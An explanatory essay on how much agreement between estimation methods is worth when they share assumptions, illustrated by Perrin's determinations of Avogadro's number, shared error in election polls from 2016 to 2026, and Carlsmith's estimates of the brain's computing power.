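The blue of the sky provides a quite different way to estimate the number. According to Lord Rayleigh's theory, air molecules scatter sunlight sideways, blue light more than red. The same mass of air divided into more and smaller molecules would scatter less light, so a fainter sky means a larger Avogadro's number. On the summit of Monte Rosa, Sella found the sun five million times as bright as the sky overhead. His measurement did not separate the colours, and it put the number only between 30 and 150. Bauer and Moulin later used green light on Mont Blanc and got between 45 and 75. A longer series by Léon Brillouin gave a provisional value of about 60.

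Radium allows a direct count of atoms. It emits alpha particles, which are helium atoms, and Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger built a detector in which each particle made the needle of an electrical instrument jump. They found that a gram of radium emits 34 billion particles a second, or 1.07 × 10¹⁸ a year. Chemists collected the helium and found that a gram of radium produces 39 cubic millimetres a year. A mole of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, about 574,000 times as much, so it must contain about 62 × 10²² atoms.

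| Phenomenon | Measurements | Theory that converts them | Assumptions the other two methods do not need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grains in water | Number of grains at each height; their size and density | Gas laws, extended to visible grains | A grain has the same average energy as a molecule; the usual formula for drag on a sphere holds for tiny grains |
| Blue of the sky | Brightness of the sky relative to the sun | Rayleigh's theory of scattering | Dust and droplets add little light; the correction for light reflected from the ground is right |
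| Radium | Alpha particles per second; volume of helium per year | Each alpha particle becomes one atom of helium gas | The detector misses no particles; no helium escapes and no other gas gets in |

### Thirteen values, about six of them independent

In *Atoms*, Perrin (1916) collected thirteen values of Avogadro's number and concluded that their agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". The values are listed below, grouped by phenomenon.

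| Phenomenon | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 | 62 |
| Brownian motion (height, displacement, rotation and diffusion of grains) | 68.3, 68.8, 65, 69 | 67.8 |
| Scattering of light (by fluids near their critical point, and by the sky) | 75, 60 | 67.5 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 64 | 64 |
| Charged droplets in a gas | 68 | 68 |
| Radioactivity (charge, helium produced, radium lost, energy) | 62.5, 64, 71, 60 | 64.4 |

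The values within a group are not independent. All four Brownian values depend on the measured radius of the grains, so a radius that is too small makes them all too high. All four radioactive values depend on counts of alpha particles, so missed particles would make them all too low. It is therefore fairer to count six separate methods than thirteen.

Even the six groups' averages are all above the modern value of 60.2, as are eleven of the thirteen individual values. The plain average of the thirteen is 66.0, almost 10% too high. Their scatter gives a standard error of 1.2, so the average is nearly five standard errors from the modern value, further off by that measure than Birge's recommended speed of light. Perrin's agreement deserved belief as evidence that molecules exist and of roughly how many there are, but it was poor evidence for the number's second digit.

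### Why the agreement persuaded sceptics

The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the best-known explanation in 1984. When events that don't influence each other coincide improbably, it is reasonable to look for a common cause. Collecting helium in a laboratory doesn't affect the brightness of the sky over Monte Rosa, so Salmon wrote that the agreement is "an utterly astonishing coincidence" if molecules don't exist. The existence of molecules would explain the agreement, because both measurements would then depend on how many there are in a mole.

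A rough calculation shows how unlikely such agreement would be by chance. Suppose there were no molecules, and each formula produced a random number drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale from a range of six orders of magnitude. Perrin's values all lie within a factor of 1.25 of each other. Six random numbers would agree that closely about once in 150 million tries, and three would about once in 1,300. The exact odds depend on the assumed range, but a handful of methods is enough to make coincidence very unlikely. Einstein recalled late in life that two methods had convinced the sceptics, Brownian motion and Max Planck's calculation from the radiation of hot bodies.

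The calculation leaves out the possibility that physicists steered towards each other's answers, as Birge suspected they had with the speed of light. The history suggests that this did not happen with Avogadro's number. Coko recounts in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* that Perrin said he was lucky that most of the other determinations were being made at the same time as his own, by people who did not know each other's results. He also found agreement where he had expected none. Einstein had derived a formula for how far a grain drifts in a given time, and three experimenters had failed to confirm it. One of them, Victor Henri, filmed the grains and concluded that the formula did not apply to them. Perrin suspected a faulty assumption in Einstein's reasoning and tested the formula only after two colleagues suggested it. About 3,000 displacements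 gave 70.5, exactly the value he had already obtained from the heights. But he had used the same grains for both measurements, and both results were 17% too high.

Coko is a little generous in counting the lack of discordant results as a strength of Perrin's case. In 1909 Perrin also tried a method based on how fast ions move through water under an electric force. Potassium gave 30 and caesium 25. He suggested that the drag formula might fail for anything so small, or that a potassium ion in water might be much smaller than an atom in the solid metal. Potassium ions are smaller than potassium atoms, so he had good reason to distrust the method. Still, these values are not among the thirteen, so anyone who sees only the final table will think the agreement was easier to get than it was.

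### All the methods assumed molecules

Every formula Perrin used assumed that molecules exist, and van Fraassen (2008) bases his dissent on this in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*. He argues that a procedure measures a molecular quantity only relative to a theory that already contains molecules, just as hanging two weights over a pulley measures their masses only if Newton's laws hold. On this view, Perrin worked with a theory in which molecules were hard elastic balls and made it possible for experiments to determine quantities in that theory that none could determine before, with different experiments giving the same value. This made atomic theory a better basis for physics than its rivals, but Perrin wasn't gathering neutral evidence that molecules exist. Van Fraassen treats the truth of atomic theory as a further question.

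The estimates all share the premise that molecules exist. A shared premise makes agreement weaker evidence only to the extent that the estimates would still agree if the premise were false. In the reservoir example, the engineers' two volumes were just as close together when the depth chart was wrong. But if there were no molecules, there would have been no reason for the numbers obtained from the sky, the grains and the radium to match. Van Fraassen himself accepts that the results could have disagreed, and the theory had met such failures before. It had predicted that the ratio of a gas's two specific heats should be about 1.67, but experiments gave 1.4, and in 1860 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought this overturned the whole hypothesis.

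Perrin also showed how to remove the premise from the results. Thirteen equations contain Avogadro's number, and eliminating it leaves twelve that relate only observable quantities. One of them uses the brightness of the yellow light at the mouth of a furnace to predict how fast grains a thousandth of a millimetre across will diffuse through water. Van Fraassen takes this as a sign of how empirical the work was. It supports Salmon's argument at least as much, because someone who rejects molecules has to accept twelve unexplained connections between furnaces, skies and radium.

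The agreement supports some of the assumptions behind the calculations more than others. In *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, Chen and Hricko argue that Perrin justified belief in discrete, countable particles and little more. They say the number can't confirm the kinetic theory of gases or Einstein's theory of Brownian motion, because Perrin used those theories to obtain it. Coko replies in effect that Perrin did use the agreement to defend his other assumptions, and this seems right for any assumption whose failure would have moved one method's value away from the rest. If the drag formula had been wrong by a factor of three for gamboge grains, the Brownian values would have differed noticeably from the others, though a 10% error could easily have gone unnoticed.

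### What makes methods different enough

Philosophers call a result robust if it holds up across different methods, but they disagree about which differences between methods matter. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins asked how to tell whether a result from a simplified mathematical model came from the model's biology or from its simplifications. He proposed comparing several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". William Wimsatt gave a probability argument, which Schupbach sets out in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. If each method misleads us with probability p, independently of the others, then all n mislead us with probability pⁿ.

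If p is one in five, thirteen methods would all mislead about once in 1.2 billion cases, and six would all mislead about once in 16,000. Anyone who applied Wimsatt's formula to Perrin's table without noticing the groups would overstate the case by a factor of nearly 80,000.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins's procedure guarantees that the models are dependent, because it requires them to share an assumption. If that assumption is false, it can produce the same false result in every model. This problem is serious for models, which derive their results from their assumptions, but much less so for Perrin, whose formulas needed measurements of the sky or counts of grains to give a result. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) explain in *Robustness analysis* that it remains contested whether agreement among models is evidence at all.

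More variety does not always mean more support, either. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), using a model in which an instrument either works or gives random answers. Suppose each instrument works with probability 0.2, and otherwise reports "yes" 20% of the time whatever the truth. Two "yes" reports from one instrument then have a likelihood ratio of 7.3, compared with only 5.1 for one "yes" from each of two instruments. Random answers would rarely be "yes" twice in a row, so a repeated "yes" is good evidence that the instrument works.

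This depends on a faulty instrument giving a new random answer each time. Physical methods more often repeat the same mistake, as Millikan's did with every drop. If a faulty instrument repeats its first answer, the ratio for one instrument used twice drops to 2.3, while the ratio for two instruments stays at 5.1. Perrin needed both kinds of check. He varied the mass of the grains by a factor of 70,000 and the viscosity of the liquid by a factor of 330, and the answer hardly changed, so the Brownian method was not erratic. He still needed methods that did not use grains to show whether it was consistently wrong.

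Jacob Stegenga and Tarun Menon distinguished two kinds of independence in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017). Lines of evidence are ontically independent if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. They are probabilistically independent if, roughly, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning about one line doesn't change what we should expect of the other. Stegenga and Menon argue that ontic independence is not enough, and that ontically independent lines can together support a hypothesis less than one of them does alone. Perrin's six groups are about as ontically independent as evidence gets, yet all six averages were too high. That may be chance, or the earlier values may have influenced some of the later experimenters.

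Schupbach thinks we should judge a new method by whether it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far, not by whether it is independent of earlier methods. The favoured hypothesis should lead us to expect the same result again, and the rival a different one. His main example is the botanist Robert Brown, who first studied the jiggling in 1827. Brown saw it in pollen from one plant and thought it might be peculiar to that plant, so he tried others. The motion might also have been a property of living matter, so he ground up minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and those particles moved too. These experiments were nearly identical and shared most of their possible faults, but each one eliminated an explanation that the previous ones had left open.

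This test explains why some methods added more than others to the case for Avogadro's number. After the height measurements, a sceptic could still have attributed the result to a wrong radius for the grains, a wrong drag formula, or electrical forces in the liquid, which many French physicists thought contributed to Brownian motion. Measuring the displacement of the same grains could not rule out a wrong radius. Estimates based on the sky involved no grains or liquid, so they avoided all three objections, but they were open to a new one about dust. Measurements using radium in a sealed vessel avoided that objection. The test is limited because it covers only rival explanations that someone has thought of. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) examines the test's limits when the methods are models.

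### The case for many weak arguments

Forecasters seldom have evidence like Perrin's, and some have argued that they should rely on many weak arguments instead of one strong one. Jonah Sinick made this case on the forum LessWrong in 2013. He argued that a conclusion resting on one seemingly strong argument fails if that argument has an unnoticed flaw, while a conclusion with many independent supports can survive losing a few. In 2014 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a similar contrast between what he called sequence thinking and cluster thinking. In sequence thinking, a person makes a best guess at each step of a single model and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, which Karnofsky favoured for decisions, a person consults several perspectives and limits the weight of each according to how uncertain it is, so that none can dominate, however extreme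 its conclusion.

Perrin's methods fit this advice well, since each was open to doubt but together they were convincing. But the advice depends heavily on the arguments being independent. Ten independent arguments that each double the odds of a conclusion multiply them by 1,024. If the ten are three arguments in different words, they should multiply the odds by only 8. Limiting the weight of each perspective doesn't prevent this overcounting, because a premise that appears in five perspectives is still counted five times.

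Weak arguments for a yes-or-no conclusion also agree too easily. Six worthless arguments that point either way at random will all favour the conclusion one time in 64, and someone looking for support can discard any that point the other way. Perrin's methods each had to produce a number, and any of them could have been wrong by a factor of a thousand, so they were much less likely to agree by chance.

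## Election polls: error that averaging does not remove

Pollsters learn the right answer within days of an election, whereas a better measurement of a physical constant may take decades. Results exist for hundreds of elections, most of them polled by several firms, so statisticians can measure the error that polls share.

### Why polls of the same election miss together

A poll's published margin of error usually covers only the chance variation in which voters are sampled. If a pollster picks 800 voters at random and they split about evenly between two candidates, each candidate's share has a standard error of √(0.25/800), or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 3.5 points. The error in the lead, which is one share minus the other, is double the error in either share.

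This calculation assumes that every voter is equally likely to end up in the sample, which is far from true. Most people don't answer pollsters, and those who do may differ politically from those who don't. Pollsters correct for this by weighting responses. If graduates make up half of a sample but only 40% of voters, each graduate counts as 0.8 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.2. This corrects the share of graduates, but the poll can still be biased if graduates who answer differ politically from graduates who don't.

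The choice of weighting targets also affects a poll's results. Strength In Numbers' *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026) describes a monthly American poll that matches its sample to census figures on age, race and education, the last presidential result, and a three-year average of party identification. Pollsters must then guess which respondents will vote. Many firms make similar guesses, so an unexpected turnout biases their polls in the same direction.

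### How large the shared error is

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level American elections between 1998 and 2014. Their model splits each poll's error into a part shared by all polls of that election and a part specific to that poll, as described earlier for dependent estimates.

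The distance between a typical poll and the average of the other polls shows how large the polls' individual errors are, and the distance between that average and the result shows their common error. The model allows the common error to change as election day approaches, and allows a poll's individual error to be larger than random sampling would produce, since firms use different methods. When Shirani-Mehr and colleagues tried the model on simulated polls with no common error, the estimated common error was only about 0.2 points. For real polls in races for senator and governor, it was about ten times as large. The figures below are for one candidate's share of the two-party vote, in percentage points.

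| Office | Typical error from random sampling alone | Typical error of real polls | Average size of the common error | How often the 95% margin contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 2.0 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 73% |
| Governor | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 74% |
| President, by state | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 88% |

If the common errors follow a normal distribution, they account for about half of the variance in Senate polls. The effective number of polls then cannot exceed about two, however many firms take part. An average of twenty Senate polls would typically be off by 2.7 points, about six times the 0.45 points expected from random sampling alone.

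Late changes of mind among voters don't seem to explain the common error, because polls taken a month before the vote were about as accurate as polls taken a week before. The error also didn't grow between 1998 and 2012, although response rates fell from 36% to 9%. When a state's polls for governor erred in one direction, its polls for senator tended to err in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.45. Over the whole period the errors favoured neither party, so a forecaster could have known the likely size of the next common error but not its direction.

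### The 2016 forecasts

On the eve of the 2016 presidential election, Nate Silver's forecasting site, FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning. Other models used what Silver called "basically the same data" and gave Trump 15%, 8%, 2% and less than 1%. The Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, gave Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance.

Trump won partly by carrying Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. FiveThirtyEight had given him chances of 21.1%, 23.0% and 16.5% in those states, according to *Epic Fail?*, an article in the statistics magazine Chance. If polling errors in the three states were independent, his chance of winning all three would be the product of these numbers, 0.8%. If the errors were perfectly correlated, he would win all three whenever he won Wisconsin, where his chance was lowest, so his chance of winning all three would be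 16.5%. With the same state forecasts, the assumption about how the errors are related changes the result by a factor of about twenty.

Wang allowed for error shared between states, though critics sometimes wrote as if he had assumed independence. Wang (2016) explained his method two days before the vote in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability*. He first combined the state polls as if their errors were unrelated, and found that every poll would have to move 2.6 points towards Trump to make the election a toss-up. He then added an error that shifted all the states at once, using the same kind of long-tailed distribution that Bailey fitted to disagreements between physicists. He still had to choose the size of that shared error. Varying the size in his formula while keeping the lead at 2.6 points gives the following results.

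| Assumed size of the shared error in the lead (points) | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.8 | 98% |
| 1.1 | 95% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 72% |

In a Princeton Election Consortium post of December 2016, Wang wrote that he had set the shared error below one point, that FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four points, and that the two sites had very similar leads for Clinton. The two models differed in many other ways, but the difference in shared error is enough to reproduce almost the whole gap between their forecasts. The day after the election, in *Looking ahead*, Wang (2016) wrote, "Polls failed, and I amplified that failure," and admitted that he had misjudged the shared error by a factor of five.

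Wang's low figure had some basis, since by his reckoning the polls taken together had missed by only about 0.6 points over the previous six presidential elections. But each election gives only one observation of the error its polls share, however many polls there are, so he had six observations, which is very few for ruling out a four-point miss.

He was also reassured that state polls, national polls and early voting all pointed to Clinton. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who worked on the study of 4,221 polls, had updated his own forecast in the same way and regretted it within hours. In *Election forecasting updating error* (2016), he wrote that polls and early-vote tallies had together produced "a false feeling of near-certainty", because he and a colleague had ignored correlations within the early-vote data.

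### What one surprising result can show

A single election can't refute a 99% forecast, because one-in-a-hundred events do happen, but it can favour one forecast over another. Trump's victory was 29 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast, which gave him a 29% chance, as under Wang's, which gave him 1%. Someone who had thought the two models equally credible should afterwards have given FiveThirtyEight's a probability of about 97%. Had Clinton won, the evidence would have favoured Wang's model by a factor of only 1.4. Trump's victory doesn't show that 29% was the right number, and it would have favoured a 50% forecast even more.

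Forecasters also publish a probability for every state, but if the states share errors, fifty forecasts in a single year amount to far fewer than fifty independent tests. Stitch Fix's *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times* (2016), a post on the clothing retailer's data-science blog, uses these state probabilities to judge the 2016 models. A forecaster who calls fifty states at 90% each should get about five wrong on average. With shared errors, though, a well-calibrated forecaster will get almost none wrong in most years and a dozen wrong in a bad one, so checking the forecaster properly takes many elections.

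### Corrections after 2016

Many state polls in 2016 did not weight by education, although graduates are more likely to answer polls and leaned towards Clinton. Pollsters widely adopted that correction, but their 2020 polls were less accurate. FiveThirtyEight forecast that Joe Biden would win Wisconsin by 8.3 points, but he won by 0.6 (Fortune, 2020). The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, reviewed the 2020 polls, which were the worst since 1980. It warned that most polls are too imprecise to show who will win a fairly close race, according to Good Morning America's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*.

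More pollsters then turned to a stronger correction, weighting by past vote. They ask respondents how they voted in the last election and weight the sample so that the answers match the actual result. Since most people vote the same way again, this removes much of the error from having too many of one party's supporters in the sample.

The association's next review, *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), found that polls had clearly improved. In the last two weeks of the campaign, polls missed the lead by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. State presidential polls were the most accurate since 1944. But the polls still overstated Democratic leads by 2.7 points on average, so most of the remaining error was in one direction. Most polls had assumed an electorate like that of 2020, but turnout rose in counties that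 had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden.

Pew Research Center already weighted its surveys by party, and in June 2025 it began weighting them by past presidential vote as well. Pew's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* gives this third underestimate of Trump as one reason for the change.

### Herding

The 2024 polls also agreed suspiciously well. In the most contested states, the standard deviation of the leads in different polls of the same state was 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Random sampling alone should produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points in polls of 800 people. A standard deviation of 2.3 would require nearly 1,900 respondents in every poll and no other source of variation. The Birge ratio, the measure used for physical constants, would be about 0.65 for polls of 800 people.

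Observers suspected herding, in which a pollster adjusts a result towards other firms' results, or withholds one that differs too much from them. Physicists measuring the speed of light did something similar when they looked for faults only until they reached the accepted value. Herding makes each published poll look more accurate, but the poll adds almost no information to the average because the pollster has partly copied that average.

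Pasek and colleagues tested for herding by comparing each poll with other firms' polls from the week before and the week after its release. Pollsters who herd can copy only polls already published, so their polls should be closer to the earlier ones. Only one firm showed that pattern. The test is weak in a race as steady as that of 2024, though, because a poll that copies an unchanging average will be equally close to the polls before and after it.

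In a second, more convincing check, Pasek and colleagues took the raw answers from several dozen polls and weighted them all by common demographics and the 2020 vote. The scatter fell to about what it was under the firms' own weights, even though no one had adjusted the results to match other polls. If a sample has too many Republicans, weighting by past vote pulls it back towards the same target as every other sample. Small scatter is therefore a reason to look for herding, but similar methods can also produce it. Either way, the polls become more dependent on each other, and Pasek and colleagues warned that similar methods "can amplify shared blind spots".

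### The 2026 midterms

The next general election, in November 2026, exposed such a blind spot. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, found for Pew that the polls correctly pointed to Democratic gains but understated their size. Polls had the Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, and they won it by about 14. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculated that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points across all races, and that they beat them in 18 of 22 Senate contests. It was the first time since 2012 that polls had underestimated Democrats by a sizeable margin.

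| Election | Average error in the Democratic lead (points) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.1 too high |
| 2018 | 0.1 too high |
| 2020 | 4.6 too high |
| 2022 | 0.6 too low |
| 2024 | 2.7 too high |
| 2026 | 3.5 too low |

The figures up to 2024 come from Pasek and colleagues, who averaged individual polls. The last figure comes from Morris, who used polling averages and nearly complete vote counts, so small differences between the figures mean little.

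Nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted by party or past vote, and Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, suggests that efforts to stop underestimating Republicans may have made pollsters underestimate Democrats. Morris, who runs a poll himself, mostly blames a later step, the modelling of who would turn out. Among his respondents who said they would definitely vote, Kamala Harris's 2024 voters outnumbered Trump's by 5.2 points, almost exactly as in the real electorate, and this group favoured Democrats for the House by 15.2 points. He thinks the samples were sound but the turnout models excluded the wrong people, and the models that relied most on whether someone had voted before seem to have done worst. He acknowledges that his check would not show whether Trump voters who had switched sides were less willing to take surveys.

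Some firms avoided most of the error. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the final *New York Times* and Siena polls missed by an average of 2.1 points in six close Senate races, while Emerson's missed by an average of 7.15 in the four it polled. AtlasIntel's last national poll had the Democrats ahead by 14.1 points when the polling average was 8.9. The AtlasIntel poll was closer to the result, so a reader who dismissed it as an outlier would have lost accuracy, although one close hit could be luck.

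Correcting the average for past bias would have increased the error. Polls overstated the Democrats' leads by 2.7 points in 2024. A forecaster who subtracted that amount from their leads in 2026 would have raised the average miss from 3.5 points to 6.2.

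## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Nobody has measured how much computing power it takes to do what a human brain does, so people who estimate it can't check their figures against a known result. They can only compare methods with each other, so they give a lot of weight to agreement between methods.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and computing power is usually measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) examines four methods of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted the figure for its forecasts of advanced AI.

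"Enough" here means enough to perform any mental task that a brain can perform, given the right software. This may be more than the minimum needed. As Carlsmith explains, counting the bricks in an existing bridge shows how many are sufficient, but not how few a better design would need. Copying the brain in detail is a separate goal, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 would take 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. For matching the brain's performance, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required below 10%. The V100, a graphics processor that then cost about $10,000, could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

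### Counting signals

The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate the brain's cells. Neurons signal each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and makes each of those neurons slightly more or less likely to produce a spike of its own.

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith assumes that a neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. A computer can represent the arrival of one spike by adding a number to a running total, which takes one FLOP. He allows up to 100 FLOPs to cover complications, such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds. The calculation is then

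FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOPs per spike

| | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOPs per spike | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Middle (on a logarithmic scale) | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.32 | 10 | 10¹⁵ |
| High | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. A very simple rule applied every 10 milliseconds would take 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electrical currents in a neuron, would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s if solved every tenth of a millisecond. Learning, which changes the strength of the synapses, adds anywhere from under 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith judges that the brain's other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread between cells, would add little, because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely aimed.

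Carlsmith's ranges for synapses, firing and learning are nearly identical. He says in a note that this is because he did not analyse them fully independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. He began with one FLOP per spike and observed that a cushion of 10 to 100 times would cover the rest.

Earlier writers had used the same approach. Carlsmith lists nine estimates published between 1989 and 2017, ranging from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. They differ mainly in the assumed number of synapses and firing rate, so he calls their usefulness "strongly correlated", meaning that if the approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

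Some of these writers also used firing rates that were probably much too high. Bostrom assumed 100 spikes per second in 1998, and in 1999 Ray Kurzweil assumed 200. In 2003 Peter Lennie used the energy each spike requires to estimate an average of 0.16 per second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings may have contributed to the higher figures, since electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith was surprised by how wrong some widely cited numbers had been. For example, neuroscientists long accepted that the brain has ten supporting cells for every neuron, but better counts put the ratio at about one to one.

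### Scaling up from part of the brain

The functional method starts with a machine that does the job of some part of the brain and multiplies its computing needs by the size of the rest. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which took about 100 calculations in his work on robot vision. The retina sends its results to the brain along a million fibres, and he allowed ten detections per second for each:

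1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain is between 10³ and 10⁶ times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses. Moravec's figure therefore implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But the retina does more than he assumed, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and adapting to different levels of light. More recently, researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict the retina's spikes. Carlsmith estimates that these networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. The networks may well use far more computation than the task requires. Still, the two estimates for the retina, the best-understood part of the visual system, differ by a factor of at least 10,000.

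Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what we see. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOPs per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so a program that kept up with them would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To get from there to the whole brain, he had to guess two things: how much more computation the program would need to be as good as a person, and how much of the visual cortex a person uses for this task. His middle guesses were 100 times and 1%. The visual cortex contains roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task would occupy 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and the whole brain would need

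10¹⁰ × 100 / 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁰ × 100 / 0.0001 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

His other guesses give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. These closely match the mechanistic range, but the middle guesses alone multiply the program's figure by 10,000. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work, Carlsmith (2020) calls his numbers for both "very made-up". He doubts that the share of the cortex has a true value, and compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

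### Energy and communication

The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If one FLOP is enough to replace whatever the brain does each time it erases a bit, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match it. A conventional computer running on 20 watts at body temperature could do fewer operations than that, because each one erases several bits. The ceiling is about 10²¹ for simple 8-bit arithmetic and about 10¹⁹ with the multiplication circuits now in use.

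The weak step is the assumption of one FLOP per bit erased. A computer can in principle do long calculations while erasing very few bits, and perhaps the brain does too. Carlsmith and most of the experts he asked about this thought it very unlikely, because the brain's parts waste so much energy. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the Landauer minimum. Carlsmith finds this argument from wasted energy stronger than the one from Landauer's principle itself, and concludes that the physics does not impose a clean upper bound.

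The communication method infers computing power from how fast signals move around the brain. Engineers sometimes rate supercomputers by how many links of a large random network they can follow per second. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, treated each spike arriving at a synapse as one link followed, and estimated that the brain follows between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ links per second. Eight leading supercomputers consistently did 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second. At that ratio, the brain's rate corresponds to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

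Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, compared the brain with a V100 instead. He roughly estimated that the V100 moves 10 times as much data as the brain over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. If the two are about equally well designed, the brain probably does no more computing than the V100, or at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Comparing memory gives a much higher estimate. It would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s to hold as much information as the brain's synapses appear to store, and together they do 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check the communication estimates closely and gives them little weight.

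### Which premises the methods share

| | Mechanistic | Functional | Limit | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result (FLOP/s) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹² to 10²⁰ | Ceilings from 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ | At most 10¹⁴, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Uses the number of neurons or synapses | Yes | To scale up | No | Yes |
| Uses the average firing rate | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Assumes that signals between cells are what matters | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
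| Assumes that one FLOP can replace a basic step in the brain | At the low end | No | Yes | No |
| Treats existing machines as a guide to the brain | For learning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Draws on advice from Dario Amodei or Paul Christiano | Both | Amodei | Christiano | Christiano |
| Draws confidence from the other methods' results | No | No | Yes | No |

AI Impacts' communication estimate and Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate are nearly the same calculation. Both start with the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second, which AI Impacts multiplies by 500 to 600 and Carlsmith by 1 to 100. Carlsmith also chose his firing rate after considering AI Impacts' best guess of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. If the brain had ten times as many synapses as people think, both estimates would rise tenfold and would agree as closely as before.

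The formula for the effective number of estimates shows roughly how much the second calculation adds. Suppose each input is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. An input whose range is w orders of magnitude wide has a variance of w²/12. The synapse count and the firing rate, which the two methods share, each span one order of magnitude and together contribute 1/6. The computation per spike spans two and contributes 1/3. If the communication method's multiplier is as uncertain as the computation per spike, the correlation r between the errors is 1/3, and the two estimates are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones.

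Even that figure is too high, because it assumes that counting spikes is the right approach. If this assumption typically introduces an error of one order of magnitude, r rises to 0.78 and the two estimates are worth only 1.12 independent ones.

The functional method is arguably more independent of the others, since whether a program can recognise pictures does not depend on how neurons fire. But it still uses neuron counts to scale up, and assumes that the rest of the brain resembles the part the program replaces. Its main weakness as confirmation is that its estimates, unlike Perrin's closely matching values for Avogadro's number, range from 10¹² to 10²⁰, so some were almost bound to fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷.

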